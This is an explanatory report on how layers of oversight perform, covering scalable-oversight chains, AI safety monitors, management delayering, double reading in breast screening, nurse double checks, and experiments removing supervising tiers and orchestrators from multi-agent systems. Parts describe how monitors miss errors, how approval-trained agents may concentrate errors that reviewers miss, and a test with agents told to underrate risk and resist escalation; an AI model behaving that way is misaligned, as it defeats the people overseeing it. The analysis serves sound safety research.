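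A theoretical objection applies even when every step succeeds. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a series of certificates, one for each stage, never adds up to a guarantee that a changing system will stay safe. Each change requires a new check, and if the check comes after the change, the new version acts unchecked until then. This is an objection to guarantees, and it leaves open whether a chain could make failure unlikely, which is all that Engels and colleagues try to estimate.

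### Steps that affect one another

Multiplying the chances of winning each step also assumes that the steps are independent. If they are not, the chance of winning a step depends on earlier outcomes, as it does for reviewers in series. Engels and colleagues measured each step separately and acknowledge that links between real steps could compound errors or reduce them.

Correlated errors make a series of reviewers less useful, as the calculations with shared blind spots showed, but they can make a chain more reliable when every step has to succeed. Suppose all four overseers in the simplified model use the same monitoring technique, which works against the whole range of models 76% of the time and otherwise fails against all of them. The steps then succeed or fail together, and the chain works 76% of the time instead of 33%. A chain of eight steps that each succeed 85% of the time would likewise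 work 85% of the time, so shortening a chain never helps under this kind of dependence.

Dependence can also make a chain worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which an initial Agent 0 helps to gather the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The plan needs a trustworthy Agent 0 and small gaps in capability between agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even with both, training agents to win human approval concentrates their remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

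An agent could therefore pass its own check and still be worse at checking the next agent than an isolated test would suggest. Suppose the success rate is 76% at the first step but, when that step succeeds, only 60% at each of the three later steps. The four-step chain would then work only 16% of the time. Single-step games can't show which kind of dependence is more common.

### Ability as a single number

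Placing overseers at equal intervals with the Elo model requires ranking every AI model on one scale of general ability. Chatbot Arena ratings are an unreliable measure of that ability. Some of the weaker models departed from the expected pattern in the counting game, and Engels and colleagues suspect that the ratings partly reflect which answers people like.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It tested nine models as safety monitors on a task that depended on whether a stated value was the right kind for the field requested. On average, the models fell 39 points short of the best achievable score, which a program of about 20 lines reached. The shortfall had no detectable relation to the models' capability, although a sample of nine could have revealed only a strong relation. Adding one sentence to the prompt, instructing the monitors to check whether the value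 fitted the field, almost eliminated the shortfall, with scores of 99.7% and 100%.

Someone designing a chain from general ratings would have attributed that shortfall to a lack of ability and put a stronger overseer in between. A clearer instruction took fewer resources and worked almost perfectly. So it makes sense to check whether the lower overseer knows what to look for before concluding that the gap is too wide to do without a middle overseer.

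### Faults that the overseers share

In the Elo model, an overseer does better the closer its opponent is to its own level. But neighbours in a chain may resemble each other in other ways too, particularly if one helped to train the next or both came from the same developer. Models are more likely to accept mistakes like their own. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising agents can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor, causing a whole layer of oversight to fail at once.

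The effect of a shared fault on the best number of steps depends on whether it can arise separately at each step or runs through the whole chain. Suppose each step of the simplified model has an additional 10% chance that the overseer misses a problem because it has the same problem itself. Three steps then succeed 23% of the time, four steps 22% and eight steps 12%, so the best number drops from four to three. If instead there is a single 10% chance that one fault runs through the whole chain, every figure in the last column of the table falls by a tenth and four steps remain best. Adding or removing overseers of the same kind doesn't fix a fault that they all share.

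Shared faults also distort the evidence people use to decide whether to trust the next model. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers by one generation of agents, each suggesting that the next generation is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

Comparing the overseers with each other will not reveal such a fault. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students that learn from several weak supervisors at once. Disagreements between the supervisors show how their errors differ, but not the error they share. A supervisor's accuracy also doesn't determine how much harm it does. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, yet the student has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether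 it can reproduce the supervisors' largest mistake.

A set of correct answers from outside the group does help. Li and Cai show that the number of these answers needed to choose well among the supervisors depends on how the supervisors differ and does not grow with the student's complexity.

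## What happened when human organisations cut managers and second checks

Companies have been cutting middle managers since the 1980s, and a few hospitals and screening programmes have more recently cut back on second checks. Research on managers mostly recorded who reported to whom and how well the work went, and rarely how many mistakes the managers caught. Research on second checks did count mistakes, so it is more directly relevant to review layers.

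### The number of people one manager can follow

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why large teams are hard to manage by counting relationships instead of people. A manager with n subordinates has n direct relationships with them. The subordinates have n(n − 1) relationships with one another, because Graicunas counted A's dealings with B separately from B's dealings with A. The manager may also deal with any one subordinate while others are present, which adds n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). The total is

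n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

With five subordinates this gives 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, and a sixth subordinate raises the total to 222. If a company merges four teams of five under one manager, the formula gives more than ten million.

Graicunas reached ten million by counting every relationship that could exist, but most of these never take up a manager's time. Later writers allowed for this by letting the limit on subordinates vary with the work. In 1951, Ralph Davis thought senior managers should have three to eight subordinates, but supervisors of physical work could have up to 30.

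Herbert Simon objected in 1946 that rules of this kind work like proverbs, because each has an equally plausible opposite. One rule is to keep spans narrow and another is to keep levels few, but a firm of a given size can narrow its spans only by adding levels. Extra levels lengthen the route between people in different branches, because a question has to go up to the first boss they share and the answer has to come back down. Simon pointed out that writers had recommended three, five or even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number.

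### Lost control and hard problems

In his 1967 model of the firm, Oliver Williamson assumed that only a fraction of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. If that fraction is α at every level, only αᵏ of the work at the bottom serves the aims of the top after k levels, so the share shrinks with each added level.

Take a firm with 4,096 workers in which every manager has eight subordinates. There are four steps from the top to the workers, so if α is 0.9, about 66% of the work serves the top's aims. If every manager has 16 subordinates instead, there are only three steps and the share rises to 73%. But a manager with 16 subordinates probably can't follow each of them as closely. If α falls below about 0.87 as a result, the flatter firm does worse than the taller one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

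In Williamson's model, managers only lose control and never correct another level's mistakes, so the model captures the case for cutting levels better than the case for keeping them.

Luis Garicano's model, from 2000, gives managers something useful to do. Workers solve common problems themselves and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. Anything that defeats this manager goes up another level. The number of workers one manager can serve depends on how often they need help:

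workers per manager = 1 ÷ (share of problems passed up × manager's time per problem)

Suppose a worker handles one problem a day and passes one in ten to a manager, who spends half a day on each. One manager can then serve 20 workers. If the workers learn enough to pass on only one in twenty, the manager can serve 40, and the firm could drop half its managers and still answer every problem.

In Garicano's model, workers always know which problems are beyond them. The worker in the lending report that compared figures from different years did not detect its mistake, so a manager who waited for questions would never have seen the paragraph. When a firm removes a manager who reads finished work, nobody has a reason to complain until the mistakes that get through do damage. Removing a manager who answers questions is easier for senior managers to notice, because the questions pile up.

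### Where decisions went when firms removed managers

The best-known evidence on delayering, the removal of levels of management, concerns senior managers at large American companies. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) used a confidential pay survey of more than 300 firms from 1986 to 1999 that recorded each senior manager's boss. In the 51 firms that took part throughout, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 7.2. Over the period, the number of positions between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter, and the number of division heads reporting directly to the chief executive tripled.

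Growth doesn't explain the wider spans, since the 51 firms employed fewer people on average in 1999 than in 1986. Mergers don't explain them either, since the average span still rose from 4.4 to 6.6 among the firms that made no large acquisition in the period.

Part of the change came from firms dropping the chief operating officer, who typically ranked between the chief executive and everyone else. The number of firms with this post fell by about 20%. Division heads were more likely to become company officers in firms without a chief operating officer, which suggests to Rajan and Wulf that the division heads took over some of that post's authority.

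General Electric made a similar change in 2002. The chairman of its finance arm, GE Capital, left, and the heads of four business units began reporting to the chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, giving him a net increase of three direct reports. Immelt explained, "I want more contact with the financial services teams." The change merged two layers, like giving an orchestrator the reviewer's job.

Wulf's later work suggests that flattening does not always give more power to people lower down. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* that the number of managers reporting to the chief executive had doubled since the mid-1980s. Most of the additional managers were functional managers, who each run one activity, such as finance, across the whole company. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, quotes Wulf's conclusion that flattening moved some decisions up to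 functional managers and made chief executives more hands-on.

A company can remove a level of management without removing the review it provided. For example, a finance chief may examine a division's budget in place of a group manager. The finance chief knows more about budgets but less about the division, and will probably catch different mistakes.

The survey can't show whether more mistakes got through, because it recorded only posts, reporting lines and pay. It also covered just a sample of the posts below the top, so it left out most of the supervisors who check daily work.

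Gittell (2001), in *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, studied supervisors of the airline staff who get planes ready to depart, using surveys, company records and qualitative fieldwork at several sites. Groups coordinated better when their supervisors had fewer subordinates, and better coordination went with better departure performance. Supervisors at American Airlines had many more subordinates than those at Southwest Airlines. The American supervisors had little contact with individual workers and few chances to watch the work, and the airline tended to rely on performance measures instead.

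On this account, much of the supervisors' value came from preventing errors, by coaching people and getting them to work together. Miss rates and escape rates don't measure that benefit. If a company removes such a supervisor, its workers may make more mistakes, and a later reviewer who catches the same share as before will let more of them through.

In a 2001 study of 24 work teams at a chemical company that had cut its workforce, Regina Hechanova-Alampay and Terry Beehr came closer to counting failures. Teams whose leaders supervised more people had more accidents and more unsafe behaviour. With so few teams and no random assignment, something else about those teams could explain the difference. The finding fits Gittell's and concerns harm rather than punctuality, but neither study separates the errors that supervisors prevented from those they caught.

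### Mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two

Breast-cancer screening has much better data on detection, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Swedish screening finds about five per 1,000 in total, so the gain from a second reading is fairly small, and many countries are short of radiologists.

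The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way to eliminate most of those second readings. Researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the radiologists could see the score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the image without them.

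*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

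| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers as a share of all cancers | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

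Interval cancers are the closest measure here to an escape rate, and the evidence on them is less clear. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in exchange for the saved work, and the result rules out an increase that large. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, and the researchers cautioned that the trial was not large enough to show superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

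The 76 extra cancers also look less impressive given that interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra ones probably grow too slowly to have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, but 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. When a radiologist finds one of these, the percentage of cancers missed falls, even if missing it would have done no harm.

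A third or fourth reader could not have caught all the interval cancers either. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, researchers re-examined the previous mammogram and found highly suspicious signs in only 20–30% of cases. Some of the other cancers were presumably invisible, like the 30 faults in the earlier example that no reviewer could detect.

### Why fewer second readings did not mean fewer cancers found

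Lång and colleagues published an interim analysis covering the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations with a score of 9 or below, which made up 92% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. The 2,875 examinations with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found, or about one for every 14 examinations. The 36,815 examinations with lower scores contained 36 cancers, about one per thousand, and six of those were among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7.

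Even if the single radiologists had performed poorly and missed half the cancers in that large low-scoring group, a second radiologist would have had to read about 1,000 examinations there for every missed cancer, and would have missed some of those cancers too. Under the approval rules compared earlier, a layer becomes harder to justify as the share of faulty items it receives shrinks. The Swedish programme kept its second reader for the images where that share was high.

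The saving depends on the score. A cancer that the program scores low gets only one reader, who also knows the score is low. The researchers deliberately gave radiologists the scores, expecting fewer false alarms on low scores and fewer missed cancers on high ones. But the radiologist's judgement is then no longer independent of the program's score. In earlier studies, the same software gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45% of interval cancers, so it was much better at picking out cancers that radiologists already caught than those they missed.

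MASAI also did not test the removal of a second reader on its own. It removed the second reader from most images and, at the same time, gave the remaining reader an AI score and marked suspicious areas. No group had single reading without AI, so nobody can tell how many cancers the lost second readings would have caught or how many the AI's marks added. The comparison group's double reading may also have been weaker than the term suggests, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. A programme whose two radiologists read independently might lose more by removing one of them.

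In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. By the trial's standard, neither result was worse than that of two radiologists. Gommers still wants at least one radiologist to read each examination, AJMC reports.

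### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the patient is a child. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring a second check for every dose.

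The case rests largely on a study by Westbrook and colleagues at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, with the two nurses working independently and not telling each other what to expect. They did so for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of doses, one nurse gave the other some information during the check, which researchers call priming. A nurse who hears the name of the drug before looking at the label is more likely to see the expected name on it.

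Errors were about as common with a second check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, they estimated that a second check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one because only 231 doses went without a full check.

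The results were better when nurses could choose whether to get a second check. They had this choice for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, and asked for a check on 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may have been good at sensing which doses needed another look. But they were also less likely to be multitasking when they asked for a check, and statistical adjustment cannot fully rule out that they were being more careful at those times, which led them both to ask for a check and to get the dose right.

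Nurses almost never checked independently in practice, so the Sydney study could not show whether independent checks would have helped. Westbrook and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Nurses who checked alone caught 66.3% of the errors and independent pairs caught 77.7%, so the share missed fell from about 34% to 22%. It would have fallen to about 11% if each nurse in a pair had done as well as a nurse working alone and their misses had been unrelated.

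Only experienced nurses benefited, with their catch rate rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught 67.0% and individuals 73.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Westbrook blames social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

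Multiplying miss rates assumes that each reviewer performs the same whether or not another follows. If a first checker relaxes because a second is coming, the second has to catch the additional errors the first now misses before it adds any benefit, and removing it may improve the first checker's work. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and colleagues, the second nurse sometimes did harm more directly, by reassuring a nurse who had rightly become suspicious. Even so, 7 of 21 pairs in the double-checking group noticed the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 in the other group.

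### A ward that dropped the second check

One American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines, except for chemotherapy and feeding through a vein. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months and found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. A double check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.9.

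Counts of reported errors can be misleading here because staff can report only the errors they notice, and the second nurse was one of the people who might have noticed. If removing that nurse let more errors through and also left fewer people to report them, the number of reports could stay level while the number of errors rose. Deaths and length of stay don't have this problem, but they depend on so much else that a moderate rise in errors might not affect them. The Sydney observers avoided the problem by watching every dose, but they did not study the removal of a second check. No study on these wards combined direct observation with such a removal.

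The wider literature is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies. Of the three good ones, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only how often nurses complied. Compliance is a poor measure of whether checks catch errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that a record of a completed check doesn't establish that the second nurse checked independently or was paying attention.

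The two settings suggest different reasons why a second check might add little. In Sweden, most images contained no cancer, so most second readings had nothing to catch. In Sydney, errors were common, but the second nurse usually started from what the first had said. Moving checks to riskier items would help in Sweden but not in Sydney, where the way the second nurse checks needs to change.

### How many agents a supervisor can follow

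Graicunas's count applies to agents only if they can all communicate with each other. In a star arrangement, 20 workers have 20 relationships with the orchestrator and none among themselves. In a mesh, the same 20 workers have 380 relationships with one another by Graicunas's method, not counting relationships that involve groups.

Even the simple arrangement gets harder for the person in charge as it grows. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) cites research on robot swarms in which the effort of directing separate groups grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Zhou proposes putting an orchestrator between the person and the agents to report progress on each goal and flag conflicts, but has not yet tested whether this helps people supervise better. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such systems can fail when oversight becomes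 overloaded faster than people can intervene.

If a supervising agent's model can take in 500 pages at once and each worker produces 25, the supervisor can read everything from 20 workers. If each worker sends a one-page summary instead, it can cover 500 workers, but it won't see the table in which one of them mixed up the years. It could also read the full work in batches, but to compare them it would need notes on the earlier batches, which are also summaries. The supervisor may reach its limit before 500 pages, since Reid and colleagues note that models tend to lose track of their task over long contexts.

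A radiologist's attention may fade over a long session, but an agent does not tire and can read each image in a new session. An agent loses this advantage if it stays in one session while its context fills up. A wide span of supervision is therefore safer for an agent that handles items separately than for one that must keep them all in context.

### Which findings carry over to agents

Williamson's problem partly applies to AI agents. They also misread instructions and leave things out of reports, and an extra level gives them another chance to do so. But how much is lost at each handover should be measured in the system concerned, because there is no reason to expect it to match the figure for a human firm.

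Garicano's division of labour works for agents only if they can tell what they don't know. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. A worker agent that is confidently wrong will not escalate the case, so the layer above will receive few cases and appear unnecessary. Before giving each supervisor more agents because few cases are escalated, a builder would need to check a sample of the cases that workers did not escalate.

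The findings on priming are probably the most useful, because the remedy is much easier to apply with agents than with nurses. The nurses told Westbrook that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Software can withhold a worker's conclusion from the reviewer until the reviewer has reached its own. This prevents one verdict from influencing the other, but it doesn't remove the errors that similar models share.

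Social loafing is harder to apply to AI agents because they, unlike nurses, have no motive to save effort by leaving a task to someone else. But an agent's output depends on its prompt, so mentioning a later check might well change how thoroughly it works. The nursing trial offers a good design for testing this, which is to measure the first reviewer both with and without a second one behind it.

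Triage should carry over to AI agents wherever their work can be ranked by risk. The Swedish researchers could trust their risk score because biopsies and a cancer registry had shown which images contained cancer. Few agent systems have comparable records. A bank may never learn which of its approved reports contained a wrong figure, and a risk score that nobody has compared with real outcomes could send the second reviewer to the wrong reports.

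Much of the remaining evidence concerns people's working lives. Rajan and Wulf found that flatter firms paid division managers less in salary and bonus, but offered a bigger rise on promotion and relied more on long-term incentives such as shares. In the American intensive care unit, the share of nurses who supported single checks rose from 59% to 94% after they had tried them. Agents have no pay, careers or morale, so a builder can ignore these effects among the agents, though not among the people who work with them. Coaching can still help agents, but an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember a supervisor's advice as a human worker would. It benefits only if someone writes the advice into its instructions, as the Salesforce team did with its rule about watching running jobs.

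## Two experiments that took supervising agents away

Two experiments led by Yubin Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directly tested how AI agents behave when they lose their supervisors, which evidence from hospitals and companies can only suggest. One removed the tiers of a medical safety system one at a time. The other ran groups of worker agents with and without an orchestrator on six kinds of task. Most of the systems did worse without their supervisors, but each removal also changed other things, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from missing supervision.

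### A medical safety system with three tiers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called TAO that assesses the risk in medical requests. TAO imitates a hospital, where a nurse may refer a case to a physician, who may refer it to a specialist.

In one example, a doctor has prescribed the wrong medicines to a patient on home dialysis and wants help writing a 50-word apology. A recruiter agent reads the request and lists the experts needed, in this case a pharmacist, an internal-medicine physician and an expert in ethics or risk management. A router agent then assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks, tier 2 gives the case a specialist review, and tier 3 settles complex or critical cases. Tier 1 can have up to three agents, tier 2 up to two, and tier 3 only one.

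Each expert gives an opinion in four parts:

- a risk level (low, medium, high or critical)
- a confidence score between 0 and 1
- the reasoning behind the assessment
- a yes-or-no flag for escalation

Experts in the same tier can discuss the case and agree on a joint flag. One flag, from an agent or the group, is enough to request escalation. The next tier can refuse the request and send the case back with feedback. Tier 2 refused 15% of the requests it received, and tier 3 refused 30%.

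So any one agent can raise the alarm within a tier, but between tiers the alarm needs a second agent's agreement. Tier 2 therefore partly serves to confirm tier 1's alarms.

A final decision agent writes the verdict, whatever the tiers conclude. It reads every opinion, a summary of every discussion and a few worked examples. It is instructed to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning instead of averaging them. In the dialysis case, tiers 1 and 2 rated the risk high, and the final decision agent raised it to critical and recommended an immediate investigation.

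No tier in TAO can approve or block a request by itself, unlike in a series of reviewers with vetoes. A tier does the most damage when it fails to flag a request, because the final decision agent then never gets the opinions of the tiers above.

TAO can also request human review, and it tended to do so when the last agent to handle the case was more confident. Agents with confidence above 0.90 had mostly rated their cases as high or critical risk. Requesting review of these cases makes sense if the ratings are right, but it doesn't help when an agent confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk.

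### What happened without each tier

Kim, Jeong and colleagues removed TAO's tiers in turn to find out what each contributed. They tested the system on 450 requests from MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful or unethical medical requests, such as asking for help with breaching a patient's confidentiality. Two language models graded the responses on a five-point scale. Safety fell most without tier 1, noticeably without tier 2 and least without tier 3. The researchers concluded that every tier was useful and that tier 1 was a vital first line of defence.

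The paper's results tables almost certainly use a scale on which 5 is safest, although its text and appendix define the score as harmfulness, so that lower is safer. The tables mark the highest scores as best. If they used the scale as defined, TAO would be among the most harmful systems tested, and removing its tiers would have made it safer. Ordinary models with no special safeguards, which also scored close to 5, would have complied with almost every harmful request. The paper mentions a similar reversal for a different, image-based benchmark, but not for MedSafetyBench.

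A bigger problem is that the tiers differ in size. Removing tier 1, the largest, did the most harm but took away three agents, while removing tier 3, the smallest, did the least harm and took away only one. The number of agents also affects accuracy. In a separate test on deciding which patients to treat first, TAO's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, although the researchers used the best division into tiers they found for each number. A fairer comparison would be between losing one tier 1 agent and losing the only tier 3 agent.

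The published algorithm raises a further doubt, because it escalates a case only if the next tier contains at least one agent. Without tier 2, no case would reach the tier 3 agent. The description of the test doesn't mention a change to this rule. If there was none, removing tier 2 in effect removed tier 3 as well, and the resulting drop in performance overstates what tier 2 contributes. In that case, the three tier 1 agents also did better alone than the three agents in tiers 2 and 3 did together, which would favour tier 1 and couldn't be explained by the number of agents.

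Tier 1 also may not supervise anyone, because TAO has no separate workers whose output the tiers review. The tier 1 agents make the first assessment themselves, so removing them is more like removing the workers. Tier 2 is the closest thing to a middle layer.

MedSafetyBench also favours the lowest tier. It rarely takes a specialist to recognise that a request to reveal a patient's records is improper. Questions about drug interactions or unusual diagnoses might have given tiers 2 and 3 more to do. Every request in the set is harmful, so a system that refused everything would get an excellent score. The removal test therefore measured something close to a miss rate and did not measure false alarms.

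The tiers added little on MedSafetyBench in any case. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in the removal test, TAO scored 4.88, while the same model without tiers scored 4.74 when answering directly and 4.90 when told to reason step by step. MedSafetyBench was the only one of five benchmarks on which another method beat TAO with this model. Removing tiers would have been more informative on a set of realistic medical prompts designed to provoke bad answers, where TAO responded appropriately 58.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method.

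Such small differences are also hard to interpret. In a test of whether discussion between agents helps, TAO scored 4.81 without discussion and 4.93 with discussion both within and between tiers. The 4.93 is 0.05 higher than TAO's score in the main results for the same benchmark and model, and that gap is more than a third of the difference between TAO and a single model.

The tiers also make the system slower and more expensive. On a sample request from MedSafetyBench, TAO took 14.4 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds for the model answering directly, and cost about eight times as much.

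### One tier instead of three

A second test kept the agents but put them all in the same tier, which is closer to delayering than deleting a tier is. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the three-tier version was more than 3.2% safer than the single-tier versions. Safety fell least when every agent was in tier 1 and most when every agent was in tier 3.

The agents' instructions may explain much of this. Tier 2 agents are told to build on or challenge tier 1's assessment, and tier 3 agents are told to synthesise the opinions they receive and resolve difficult cases. When every agent is in tier 3, there are no lower opinions to synthesise. Only the tier 1 instructions make sense without a tier below. A company that flattened its system would presumably rewrite the instructions, and might lose less.

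The researchers also had one agent play all three tiers, including the escalations and the replies. It did only slightly worse than the full system in this comparison. In the main results, it scored 4.86 on MedSafetyBench with Gemini 2.0 Flash, against TAO's 4.88, and 4.98 with OpenAI's o3, against TAO's 4.89. Checking a request at three levels of scrutiny may help more than using separate agents for each level.

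### Strong models in the lowest tier

Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that TAO was safer with the strongest model in tier 1 and the weakest in tier 3 than with the reverse order. With the strongest model in tier 1, it was almost as safe as with the strongest model in every tier. The reverse order seems natural because it puts cheap models at the bottom and gives the hardest cases to the best, most expensive model.

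This makes sense in a system that depends on escalation. A strong model in tier 3 can't help with a case that a weak model in tier 1 fails to escalate. But the test has the same headcount problem as the removal test. In a full team, the strongest model runs three of the six experts if it is placed in tier 1, but only one if it is placed in tier 3. The safer order could be safer simply because more of its agents run on the strong model. It also costs more, since tier 1 normally reads every case and tier 3 reads only a few.

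Kim's second experiment found something similar in groups with an orchestrator. On a web-research task, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three developers' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers also beat a group in which every agent was strong, by 42% to 32%. With OpenAI's and Google's models, replacing the strong orchestrator in an all-strong group with a weak one made results worse. Here, too, each group had more workers than orchestrators.

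### Corrupted agents and human doctors

An agent that is wrong can do more harm than a missing one, because it can reassure the others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this by telling some of TAO's agents to underrate risks, justify doing too little and resist escalation. Safety fell as the proportion of these agents rose, but TAO stayed safer than two other multi-agent medical systems. The escalation rule may have helped, since one honest agent can request escalation even if the rest of its tier objects.

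The researchers also tried adding human reviewers. On 20 decisions about which patients to treat first, TAO was right 8 times by itself and 12 times with feedback from doctors. The feedback never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Six doctors making the same decisions unaided were right 51.8% of the time on average. The combination did better than either alone, but 20 cases are too few to estimate by how much.

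### Workers with and without an orchestrator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents. The simplest is a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several workers do the task separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The centralised arrangement is a star whose orchestrator also checks the workers' results over several rounds. The decentralised arrangement is a mesh in which the workers debate until they agree. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator and lets workers talk to one another.

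The study covered 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of those models on another two because Anthropic had withdrawn one by then. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A group of agents can beat a single agent just by doing more work, so Kim, Gu and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps. A single agent could therefore take more steps than any one member of a group. All the arrangements used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, with about 670 tokens per turn, while the centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens per turn. In this design, supervision takes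 up resources that the workers could have used for the task.

Token use was not perfectly matched. Centralised groups had almost the same average success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The budget presumably covered the agents' reasoning but left out much of what they sent each other.

The difference between the centralised and independent arrangements shows the effect of removing the orchestrator. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

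| Task | Single agent | Workers with orchestrator | Workers alone | Change without orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% | −8 points |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% | −6 points |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% | −11 points |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% | −11 points |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% | −6 points |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% | +7 points |

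(The changes are calculated before rounding.)

Workers did better with an orchestrator on five of the six types of task. The exception, command-line work, could be due to chance, because each model attempted only 20 of those tasks in each arrangement. The results for fixing software also come from too few attempts to rule out chance.

The most quoted result is the 80.8% improvement in financial analysis, where success rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with an orchestrated group. About 20 of those 28 points came from having several agents on the problem rather than from supervision, since workers who never communicated with each other or an orchestrator had already reached 55%. The work divides easily because one worker can read the news and regulators' announcements while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one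 after another, and in the researchers' example its analysis lacked depth.

Planning in Minecraft showed the reverse. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrated group assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

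Splitting the task between several agents lowered the success rate, and the orchestrator made up for part of the loss. The success rate halved to 28% when an orchestrator supervised the workers, and fell to 17% when they had no orchestrator. Readers who saw only the centralised result could wrongly blame the orchestrator for the drop. Whether a task needs several agents is a separate question from whether those agents need a supervisor, and comparing a single agent with a supervised group can't separate the two effects.

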